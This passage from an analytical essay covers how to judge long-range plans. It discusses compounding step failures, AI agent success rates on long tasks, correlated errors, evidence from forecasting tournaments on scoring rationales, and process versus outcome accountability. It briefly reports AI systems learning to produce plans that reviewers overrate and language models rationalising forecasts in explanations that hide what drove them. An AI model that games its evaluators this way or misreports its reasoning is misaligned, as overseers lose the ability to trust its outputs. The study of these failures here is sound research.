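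Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get the probability distributions that this method needs. The minister would have trouble getting them, because the obvious way to learn how large reviewers' errors are is to compare old ratings with results, and ten-year programmes produce few results. The calculation also assumes that reviewers' errors are random across plans. An AI system trained to score highly may learn to produce plans that reviewers overrate, and then even the corrected value could be too high.

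### Plans with many steps

A plan whose reasoning has no mistakes can also fail because too many things have to go right. If it has 20 steps and each independently works 95% of the time, the chance that they all work is 36% (0.95²⁰), the same as the chance calculated earlier that 20 steps of reasoning are all sound. With 40 steps the chance is 13%. To have a 90% chance of completing 20 steps, each would need to work about 99.5% of the time.

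Multiplying the steps' chances is right only if the steps are independent. Suppose all 20 steps of Anna's screening programme depend on the same budget and nothing else can go wrong. If there is a 95% chance that parliament approves the budget, the whole programme also has a 95% chance of success. Dependence can also push the programme's chance below 36%, for example if two clinics compete for the same nurses, so that success at one makes failure at the other more likely.

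Tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, provide some evidence about how failures build up. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed tests by the research organisation METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. The results roughly fitted a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time would complete a two-hour task a quarter of the time. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

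The model also predicts that an agent's 80% task length, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% length. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% length was only a quarter to a sixth of the 50% length. Ord himself concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on.

But a falling failure rate across many tasks need not mean that any task gets safer as it proceeds. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. At the first step, 5.5% of tasks fail. By the twentieth, most of the hard tasks have failed, so only about 2.3% of the remaining tasks fail at that step. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves more generally that the success curves researchers usually fit can never rule out a failure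 rate that rises within each task.

The mixture also raises the share of plans that complete all 20 steps. About 47% do, compared with 32% if every plan had the average first-step success rate of 94.5% at every step.

Zhao also tested whether the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two AI models, accuracy on these shared steps was lower when the task had twice as many steps. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of information that the models had to read. The task was artificial, but the findings are a reason not to predict how an AI system will do on long plans by multiplying its results on short ones.

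A plan can recover from an error if someone notices it while they can still fix it. If Anna's team catches and repairs four out of five failures, each step works 99% of the time and all 20 work 82% of the time. If each step instead has an independent backup that is also 95% reliable, the whole plan works about 95% of the time.

METR's researchers read a sample of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. But agents still struggled without clear feedback. That is a bad sign for a ten-year health programme, where the first evidence of a mistake may be a death rate published in year six.

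Humans in METR's data also did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. He also points out that combining people of different ability would produce the same pattern, just as combining easy and hard plans does.

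### Random errors and shared errors

Averaging and backups both rely on errors being at least partly independent. Suppose Anna's programme runs in 100 towns, and her forecast for each town is typically wrong by 10 percentage points for local reasons, such as a good clinic manager or a flooded road. These errors mostly cancel out, so the typical error in the national average is only about 1 point. But if she has also assumed that patients will keep taking their pills, and this makes every forecast 5 points too high, averaging won't reduce that error, however many towns there are. Similarly, a second drug supplier doesn't help if both suppliers buy their ingredients from the same factory and it closes.

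Asking more advisers runs into the same limit. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that many advisers with related errors can be worth only a few independent ones. If all the advisers are equally accurate and the errors of any two correlate 0.25, no number of them is worth more than four independent advisers. If the minister consults 50 experts who all learned about screening from the same hospital trials, their agreement will probably reassure her much more than it should.

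Shared errors make the optimizer's curse milder. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the chooser picks an overestimated option. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chance falls to 50%, and the errors average zero over many such choices.

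The shared error remains in any one choice, though. If assuming that patients will take their pills inflates the predicted benefit of every screening plan equally, the minister can still pick the best screening plan. But the error biases her comparison of that plan with Ben's, because cutting the salt in bread does not require anyone to remember a pill.

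## Do forecasters who explain their reasoning well predict better?

Forecasting tournaments are the nearest thing to an archive of written reasoning matched with outcomes. Thousands of people assign probabilities to events such as elections and missile launches, and many also write a rationale explaining their forecast. The outcomes are known within months, so researchers can check whether the people who explained their forecasts well also predicted well.

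Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, using rationales from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015.

### Sixty patterns of reasoning

The tournament produced 424,764 rationales, but many contain no reasoning. The phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times. Karvetski and colleagues kept only the first rationale that each forecaster wrote on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words, much shorter than Anna's memo. One forecaster, for example, gave a 2% chance that six-country talks with North Korea would resume before January 2014, because little time remained and Kim had not signalled any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

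Before scoring the full sample, the researchers described sixty patterns of reasoning and predicted how most of them would relate to accuracy. They expected better forecasts to go with "statistical reasoning", such as working out a base rate from past cases, and worse ones with "simplification bias", which means oversimplifying a complicated situation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then scored every rationale on each pattern as 0 (no evidence), 1 (some evidence) or 2 (clear evidence). The scoring cost about $400.

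The researchers combined the pattern scores into one composite, using a statistical method that drops weak predictors. They chose the weights that best predicted accuracy in one part of the data and tested the composite on another part. The composite therefore measures how closely a rationale resembles those that went with accurate forecasts before, which is not quite the same as how sound it is. Because the weights come from past results, a minister without such results would have to guess them.

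Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. For a single forecast, they subtracted the forecaster's Brier score from that of the crowd, defined as the median of the previous eleven forecasts. If the crowd said 60%, the forecaster said 80% and the event happened, the forecaster gained 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If it did not happen, the forecaster lost 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. For a whole season, they compared each forecaster's score on each question with everyone else's and averaged the results. They included only people who had written proper rationales on at least ten questions.

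### Better at finding bad forecasts than good ones

The composite correlated 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season, when much of the luck averages out. The corresponding correlations for older text-analysis software, which mostly counts types of words, were 0.06 and 0.39. Of the 23 patterns clearly related to the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 went in the direction the researchers had predicted. Extreme confidence was the strongest predictor of inaccuracy in a single rationale. Among forecasters, simplification and a failure to consider similar past cases predicted lower accuracy, while attention to timing predicted higher accuracy.

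Accuracy improved most with rationale quality among the weakest rationales. When the researchers sorted all the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by an average of 0.13. A forecaster would do that much worse by saying 47% when the crowd says 30% and the event doesn't happen. By the third group the gap was 0.04, about the average for all forecasts. Accuracy then rose by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The comparison among forecasters used a different scale, on which accuracy rose by 0.24 in the bottom third, 0.12 in the middle third and 0.08 in the top third.

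Such a score is therefore more useful for screening out the worst candidates than for picking the best. Throwing out the lowest-scoring ninth of forecasts would remove about a quarter of the average loss to the crowd. A minister choosing between two decent memos would learn little from their scores.

A test of group forecasts gave a similar result. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on a question and combined only the ten or twenty with the highest-scoring rationales. This was little more accurate than combining all thirty, especially when they used the median, which already limits the influence of a few bad forecasts. Choosing forecasters by their average reasoning score across many rationales worked better.

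### Reasoning compared with a track record

How good is 0.19? To find out, Karvetski and colleagues compared the reasoning score with other information that an employer might have about a forecaster. They fitted the composite on one season and tested it on the next, which gave these average correlations with accuracy:

| What the employer knows | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
|---|---|---|
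| Reasoning score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of changes to forecasts | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Length of rationales | 0.03 | 0.30 |

No indicator predicted the accuracy of single forecasts well, though the reasoning score did slightly better than a year's track record. The track record was clearly the best predictor of how forecasters did over a season. The seasonal figures probably overstate how well every indicator in the table predicts accuracy, because the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy for the season by the share of questions they had answered. An indicator could therefore do well partly because it reflected who put in the most work.

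Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found a weaker link between past and future accuracy in a later tournament. Among 326 volunteers, accuracy on the first 94 questions correlated 0.36 to 0.40 with accuracy on the next 94, depending on the measure of accuracy. Scores on intelligence tests correlated about 0.2 with accuracy, and open-minded thinking slightly less.

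Himmelstein and colleagues examined how long it takes for a track record to become more useful than other information for identifying good forecasters, though they did not score rationales. Tests and questionnaires helped most at the beginning, but past performance was the better guide once as few as 20 questions had resolved. Until about 40 had resolved, the most useful part of that record was how many forecasts a person had made, rather than how accurate they had been.

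Forecasters in a tournament get twenty results quickly, but an adviser who started one ten-year health programme every year would wait 29 years for the twentieth. The best predictor in the table is therefore the one the minister is least likely to have, whereas the adviser's reasoning can be scored from a memo alone.

### When the scorer may already know the answer

GPT-4o was trained on text written up to October 2023, long after the ACE questions had resolved. If its training data showed that the talks with North Korea never resumed, it might have given a lower rating to a rationale predicting that they would, much as Baron and Hershey's students gave a physician's decision a lower rating when the patient died.

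Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the composite, without refitting it, to 42,809 rationales from a separate experiment whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025, too late for GPT-4o to have learned the results in training. The forecasters were new, and they gave ranges for numbers instead of probabilities for events. The composite still correlated 0.16 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.46 with the accuracy of forecasters. So GPT-4o's memory of past events can't have produced most of the original result, although the new experiment had only 24 questions.

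### What human readers reward

In the final ACE season, the organisers showed some rationales to other forecasters who had already made forecasts on the same questions. These forecasters rated each rationale's usefulness from 1 to 5 against CHAMPS KNOW, the tournament's checklist for good forecasting. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales.

The average rating correlated only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, while the composite correlated 0.23 on the same rationales. The correlations with each forecaster's accuracy over the season were 0.40 and 0.50, respectively, but with only 141 forecasters, that difference could be due to chance.

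The raters mostly liked the right things. They preferred facts and concrete detail, and marked down gut feelings and vague generalities. But they gave these features the wrong weights:

- **Length.** Ratings correlated 0.62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count), which had almost no relation to the accuracy of single forecasts. In this sample the correlation was −0.03.
- **Overconfidence.** Extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign of a poor forecast once the other patterns were taken into account, and the raters hardly penalised it.

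Some of GPT-4o's advantage over the raters may come from the forecast probability, which it was given along with the rationale. The raters saw only the rationale, so they could not check whether the forecast matched it, which was one of the most heavily weighted patterns in the composite. GPT-4o could detect, for example, that someone had written a cautious paragraph and then forecast 98%.

Raters also disagreed with each other. Scores from two people who had rated many of the same rationales correlated only 0.33 on average, and when the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, pairs agreed 68.6% of the time. Yet this noise can't explain the 0.07. About eleven people rated each rationale, and if those pairs were typical, the averages of two separate groups of eleven would correlate about 0.84:

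(11 × 0.33) / (1 + 10 × 0.33) ≈ 0.84

So the group's preferences were fairly stable but had little to do with accuracy. On the same assumptions, adding more raters would raise the correlation with accuracy from 0.07 to at most about 0.08, and a single rater's correlation would be about 0.04.

Human readers did much better in the 2025 experiment. Participants rated how much each rationale helped them revise their own forecasts, and their average ratings correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly but clearly better than the composite's 0.16. The ratings also still separated better forecasts from worse ones among the middling and good rationales, where the composite barely did. The composite was again the better predictor of forecasters' accuracy over many questions, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.33 for the ratings.

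Karvetski and colleagues conclude that the comparison for single forecasts depends on the setting, but they do not isolate the reason. Asking "did this help you?" may work better than asking people to apply a checklist, though the questions, the forecasters and the type of forecast also differed. Length was still the feature most strongly correlated with the ratings (0.53), so readers still rewarded long answers.

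### What the correlation leaves open

Karvetski and colleagues warn that a rationale is an imperfect record of reasoning. People leave out things they find hard to put into words, run out of time, or make up the justification afterwards. The researchers also stress that their results are correlational, so teaching people to write this way might not make them more accurate. All the evidence comes from forecasting, mostly of geopolitics, where someone else has already chosen a clear question, whereas the author of a ten-year health plan also has to think of the options.

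Forecasters in the ACE tournament wrote their explanations before GPT-4o existed, so they could not have tailored them to its scoring. The correlations might not hold once people write to raise their scores.

### Earlier evidence from forecasters

The 2026 results fit earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the study's co-authors. For the project behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected forecasts from political experts, mostly for one to five years ahead. According to *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), the book did not show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although people often remember it that way. Experts did struggle to beat specialists from other fields. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when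 predicting changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. How forecasters thought about a subject predicted their accuracy better than their expertise in it did, and the better forecasters tended to give explanations that weighed conflicting considerations.

Four years before the sixty-pattern study, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues tested two such habits in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. One was the use of comparison classes, sets of similar past cases from which a forecaster can estimate a base rate. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster speculated about Kim's need for attention. Another used a comparison class, noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017.

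Software scores for this habit correlated with accuracy at 0.18 among 485 people hired through an online job marketplace and at 0.32 in the ACE tournament. The other habit, weighing conflicting points of view, correlated with accuracy at 0.20 in the online group and 0.28 in the tournament. In the online group, listing more reasons for the same side correlated with accuracy at only 0.11, no better than word count. The ACE results do not independently support the 2026 study, because both used rationales from the same tournament.

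Forecasters' own reports of how they had reasoned predicted accuracy much less well than the software's analysis of what they had written. In the final ACE season, they could tick a box to say that they had used a comparison class. Ticking it correlated 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's analysis, and the two measures correlated only 0.29 with each other. A minister who wants to know whether Anna considered similar programmes would do better to look for them in the memo than to ask her.

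### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

The ACE questions stayed open for weeks or months, while Anna's programme needs ten years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that there is little evidence about forecasts that far ahead because the ideal experiment takes at least ten years to produce a result, so most people argue from a few famous successes or failures.

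Tetlock had asked a few such questions early enough. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change or regions secede. In 2022 the last answers came in. These were the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
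|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows come from always forecasting the actual frequency, which nobody could have known at the time, so beating them over 25 years is impressive. When a country acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, specialists had given it a 72% chance on average, and other forecasters had given it 52%.

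Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons grew from 0.01 at 5 years to 0.03 at 25. They had no advantage on borders over any period. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on better-understood principles than breaking up a country does. If so, whether anyone has useful knowledge of the subject matters for a long-range plan, as well as how far ahead the results are. People may have more useful knowledge about blood pressure, for example, than about borders.

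None of this tests whether good explanations go with good long-range forecasts, because nobody scored the rationales. The closest measure is whether people's probabilities fitted together. Someone who sees the same risk *p* in every five-year period, independent of the others, should put the risk over *T* periods at:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

If the yearly risk stays constant, a 20% risk over 5 years becomes 36% over 10 years and 67% over 25. Forecasters' longer-range estimates differed from those implied by their own 5-year forecasts by about 8 percentage points on average. Tetlock and colleagues argue that the nuclear specialists were the most accurate and the most consistent, at least when they started from a risk of 10% or more. But across the whole sample, specialists were not significantly more consistent than the others. These results are at most weak evidence that sounder reasoning improved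 accuracy.

The study also has serious weaknesses, most of which its authors point out. Only four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists. They spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of all forecasts were zero, partly because the scale had nothing between 0 and 10%. The researchers chose to ask about things that change slowly. The only new nuclear powers were India, Pakistan and North Korea, so the specialists' advantage rests on far fewer independent events than the number of forecasts suggests.

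Another of Tetlock's questions shows how much a long-range record can depend on luck. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the other forecasters said 13%. No such war happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the same reasoning would have given the specialists the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73.

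Argument may not settle many disagreements before the results are known, either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) debate threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists started out more worried, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. If skilled readers can't agree on which arguments are better, their ratings of those arguments can't be a very accurate guide to which forecasts are better.

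### The reasoning of AI forecasters

A few researchers have asked whether language models that explain their forecasts better also predict better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used a language model to rate other models' reasoning on five points, including their choice of sources and how well they combined the evidence. The models differed most in how they combined evidence and in whether their probabilities followed from their reasoning. GPT-5 scored highest on both and also predicted best.

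That is encouraging, but GPT-5 may have been the more capable model, better at writing and at predicting for unrelated reasons. The researchers also had people rate 170 predictions without seeing the judge's scores. Their ratings differed from the judge's by an average of less than half a point, on a scale with a maximum of 4. Given how the ACE raters did, agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge gives higher scores to the reasoning that leads to accuracy.

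*TimeOmni-o1* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about data recorded over time. An AI judge scored how well the system's reasoning supported its answers, from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 4.90 and wrong ones 4.43. This small gap appeared in all 12 subject areas, so the score gives some information about whether an answer is right, but the judge still rated the reasoning behind wrong answers very highly. The questions were about understanding existing data, which may be easier to judge than forecasts of events.

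*WorldReasoner* (2026) makes a similar comparison for real events, scoring reasoning and evidence separately from the forecast's accuracy. The researchers treat the results for individual models as exploratory because few forecasts remained after they removed questions the models might already have known about.

Changing how a model reasons is a stronger test than comparing models. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested instructions such as starting from the base rate and thinking step by step. Most made almost no difference. After correction for the number of prompts tested, the only clear effect was that a method written by a superforecaster made the forecasts worse. Using comparison classes is associated with accuracy in people, but telling these models to use them did not improve their accuracy. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may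 respond differently.

More information can also make a forecast worse while making the argument for it look better. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions, with and without recent news. Without news, one model correctly doubted that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a date in June 2025, citing the index's tendency to fall back and the few trading days left. After reading about record highs and analysts' rising targets, it changed its answer to yes. In another case, a model correctly predicted that applications to an academic programme called MATS would open in March, but changed its answer after reading news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which is also called MATS.

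Each version gave plausible reasons. News helped in some areas but not others. With news added, GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%, while Claude 3.7's accuracy on technology fell from 68% to 52%. Each area had only 25 questions, so one answer changes the accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the examples are more instructive than the percentages.

Both people and models can make up a rationale after they have reached a forecast. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) examined models that were asked to forecast past events as if they did not know the outcomes. A model's argument can mention nothing after the cutoff date even when knowledge of the outcome has influenced its forecast. Models trained to reason at length wrote the cleanest explanations, but their forecasts differed most from those made in genuine ignorance. The paper takes this as a sign that such training teaches models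 to rationalise their predictions.

A model's internal activity is sometimes a better guide to whether its forecast is correct than what the model writes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes, simple programs that read this activity, to estimate how likely a forecast was to be correct. In the two GLM models it tested, the probes' estimates matched the actual success rates much more closely than the models' stated confidence did.

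## Does holding people to a good process improve their results?

Forecasters who explain themselves well tend to predict better, but the minister still has to decide what to do about her advisers. She could send them on a course in careful reasoning. She could also evaluate them on how they reach their judgments (process accountability) instead of on their results (outcome accountability). Researchers have tested courses and rewards with forecasters, mandatory methods with intelligence analysts, and checklists with surgeons.

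### A one-hour course in forecasting

Each year, the Good Judgment Project, the university team that won the ACE tournament, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to take an online course of about an hour and others to take no course. The course eventually became known as CHAMPS KNOW, after its ten principles. The first six are about reasoning: find comparison classes, hunt for information, adjust forecasts as time passes, use mathematical models, hold post-mortems on old forecasts, and select how much effort each question deserves. The other four are about politics: know the power players, learn the norms and protocols of institutions, consider other perspectives, and allow for wildcards.

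Forecasters given an hour of training had better Brier scores than untrained ones in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.25 to 0.225.

It is less clear which part of the course helped. In the first year, another randomly chosen group took a different course, which taught them to question assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases. Their scores improved by 11%, as much as the other group's. Something the two courses shared, such as warnings about common biases, may explain most of the improvement.

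Forecasters ticked boxes to report which principles they had used, but these reports don't establish whether following a good process improves results. Using comparison classes was associated with better forecasts. Holding post-mortems was associated with worse ones, but probably only because people usually hold them after a forecast has gone badly.

Researchers also dispute whether the course improved forecasting at all. Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, concluded from the first two years that both training and teamwork made people more accurate. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Forecasters had chosen which questions to answer and when, and someone who picks easy questions and answers them late will look skilled.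 When Hauenstein and colleagues separated these habits from underlying ability, the benefits of training and teamwork shrank, largely disappeared or reversed.

Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that choosing questions and timing answers well are part of being a good forecaster. She proposes that the two sides run a new tournament together, in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period. That would be a fair test, but Hauenstein and colleagues' measure seems more relevant to the minister, because her advisers have to answer her question this week and can't wait until the programme's ninth year to see how it is going.

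### Rewarding the process

In the last ACE season, from August 2014 to June 2015, the Good Judgment Project also tested rewards. It gave 1,850 volunteers the CHAMPS KNOW course and then randomly assigned each of them to one of three kinds of accountability. They could forecast on up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more of Ukraine by the end of the year.

The team told the outcome group that only accuracy mattered, however they achieved it. They received a Brier score whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month. The team told the process group that it would judge them on the quality of their forecasting process, and that bad luck on a question could not hurt their score. A hybrid group received both scores, weighted equally.

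The process score ran from 0 to 100 and had two halves:

- **Behaviour.** The team searched three years of tournament data for behaviour that had gone with accuracy. It settled on four measures: how many forecasts people made per question, how many links they put in their explanations, how often they clicked on news stories, and how many explanations they marked as their best work.
- **Ratings.** This half came from other forecasters' ratings of the explanations, the kind that Karvetski and colleagues later found to be only weakly related to the accuracy of single forecasts. The raters had taken the same course and were not competing with the writers.

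Few organisations could build a process score on so much evidence. Forecasters knew roughly how the team calculated the behaviour half but not which measures it used, so that half was harder to game.

To compare the groups, the researchers averaged everyone's forecasts within each group on each day and scored the averages. This avoids much of the dispute about training, because all three groups had an average forecast on the same questions at the same times. The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions these figures are double those on the scale used so far:

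| Accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The process group did worst. The difference between scores of 0.28 and 0.33 is about the same as between always assigning a 63% probability to what actually happens and always assigning it 59%. This difference is 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

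The gap was smaller still for individuals. Process forecasters scored 0.018 worse than outcome forecasters on average, and a second measure of accuracy showed no clear difference. The gap may have been larger for averaged forecasts because people who try to satisfy the same guidelines make similar mistakes, which averaging does not remove. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The researchers had expected the process group to do better at first, while the guidelines protected people from beginners' errors, and the outcome group to overtake it later. Individuals in the two groups were in fact about equally accurate on questions early in the season, but the outcome group was ahead on later ones, as expected. The difference between the group averages also grew over the season and over the life of each question, although the growth over the season was much clearer on one measure of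 accuracy than on the Brier score.

### Why better habits did not win

In all three groups, people who reported using more of the CHAMPS KNOW principles were more accurate, and the relationship was about equally strong in each. The process and hybrid groups followed the guidelines more diligently than the third group. If good process causes accuracy, the process group should have done at least as well as the others.

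The size of the relationship explains part of the puzzle. On a standardised scale of accuracy, ticking one more principle per forecast went with an improvement of 0.04. At the same number of ticks, the process group was 0.10 behind the outcome group. At that rate, process forecasters would have needed to tick about two and a half more principles per forecast to catch up, but the average across all groups was 1.6. The relationship also may not be causal, since careful people probably tick more boxes and also forecast better.

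The outcome group also got more feedback during the season. Both groups learned how each question turned out, but the process group got its detailed accuracy scores only after the season ended. Someone who sees a bad Brier score every time they forecast 95% will probably stop doing so, whatever guidelines they were given. Because the experiment changed the feedback as well as the reward, we can't tell how much of the gap came from each.

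The process group's feedback was not ideal either. For the first three months, its members received examples of good explanations instead of their ratings, because the team was still checking whether the ratings meant anything. In a sample letter to the group, the team first told forecasters, apparently by mistake, that it would judge them on accuracy, and then explained the process score. The researchers accept that an improved version of process accountability might have worked better.

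### More persuasive, but no more helpful per update

Rewarding process did produce explanations that readers liked. Raters found the process and hybrid groups' explanations more useful than the outcome group's, and were more likely to change their own forecasts after reading them. When the researchers took account of length and of how many principles the writer reported using, most of the difference in ratings disappeared. (The raters could see the length but not the ticks.)

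When readers changed a forecast, the change improved it 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. A thousand explanations from the process group, whose reasoning was under evaluation, would lead to about 106 changes, 90 for the better and 16 for the worse. A thousand from the outcome group would lead to about 82 changes, 70 for the better and 12 for the worse. Process accountability therefore helped readers more in total because it led to more changes.

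This suggests that process accountability can be useful even where it does not make the author more accurate. If Anna has to explain herself well, her colleagues may learn more from her memo. But anyone who reads the memo to decide whether to trust her has reason to be cautious, because the process group was the most persuasive of the three and the least accurate.

### What the experiment can say about slow tasks

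The minister can't reward results that arrive in ten years, so her choice is between rewarding good reasoning and rewarding nothing. The experiment provides little evidence about that choice. It included forecasters who were not accountable for anything, and their average forecast scored 0.41, much worse than the process group's 0.33. But the team did not assign people at random between this group and the main experiment. The unaccountable forecasters had mostly joined after reading about the tournament in the press, used a separate website, and received neither training nor feedback. These differences could explain the gap, though training alone probably doesn't, since in a side comparison of trained and untrained forecasters who were both accountable for outcomes, the average forecasts scored 0.28 and 0.27.

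That last comparison sits awkwardly with the benefits of CHAMPS KNOW for individuals. Perhaps averaging removes the same errors that the training does.

The conditions also suited outcome accountability unusually well, because there were more than 130 questions, each with a definite answer, and results arrived throughout the season. The researchers think their results apply best to forecasts one to two years ahead.

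The experiment is good evidence that a ministry with plenty of fast, reliable results should not replace them with a process score. It also gives mild support for combining process and outcome accountability, since individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group and wrote more persuasive explanations. It does not show that process accountability is worthless when there is nothing else to reward.

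### Simple and complicated judgments

The result surprised many psychologists, because most earlier laboratory studies had favoured process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) review these studies in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. People who had to justify how they decided put less additional money into failing projects, gave probabilities that better matched how often they were right, and searched for information more thoroughly. One proposed reason is that worrying about results makes people rigid, whereas people accountable for process know they will be safe if they use a defensible method.

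Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what their evaluators considered good reasoning, so the safest strategy was to think about the problem from every side. Employees usually know what their boss likes and can provide it, even when the official method is poor.

The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently in ways unrelated to accountability. Researchers often told participants in the process group that someone would interview them about their thinking, which might have made them feel valued. Participants in the outcome group sometimes got only a cash bonus for right answers.

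The kind of task seems to matter too. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people learned to predict a number from several clues. In the simple tasks, each clue added or subtracted a fixed amount, much as a doctor might estimate a patient's risk by adding points for age, smoking and blood pressure. In the complicated tasks, the clues interacted, as when two drugs are each harmless alone but dangerous together.

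Process accountability improved judgments in the simple tasks but not in the complicated ones. De Langhe and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a case either by working out a rule for each clue or by comparing it with similar cases they remember. Having to justify themselves makes people work out the rules more carefully but doesn't change how they compare cases. Rules work well in the simple tasks, where the clues add up, but badly in the complicated ones, where the clues interact.

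Even the advantage in simple tasks is uncertain, because a later paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no effect on accuracy. But if de Langhe and colleagues are right, process accountability is least likely to help where it is most needed, in complex tasks such as judging a ten-year health programme, whose effects depend on how budgets, nurses, drug supplies and patients' habits interact.

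Patil and colleagues also mention a 1986 experiment in which people who were accountable for accuracy relied less on a simple rule the researchers had given them. Process accountability, by contrast, keeps people close to the official method, which helps only if that method is better than what they would have done on their own.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

After American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress required analysts to use structured techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for avoiding bias. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to stop analysts from favouring evidence that supports their first idea. Researchers have compared this official method with what analysts do on their own.

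The analyst lists every hypothesis across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). After removing evidence that does not help tell the hypotheses apart, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on a few key pieces of evidence and lists future signs that would confirm or overturn it.

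This looks rigorous, but it breaks with probability theory in important ways. The correct rule, Bayes' theorem, can be written for two hypotheses as:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A is true / chance of the evidence if B is true)

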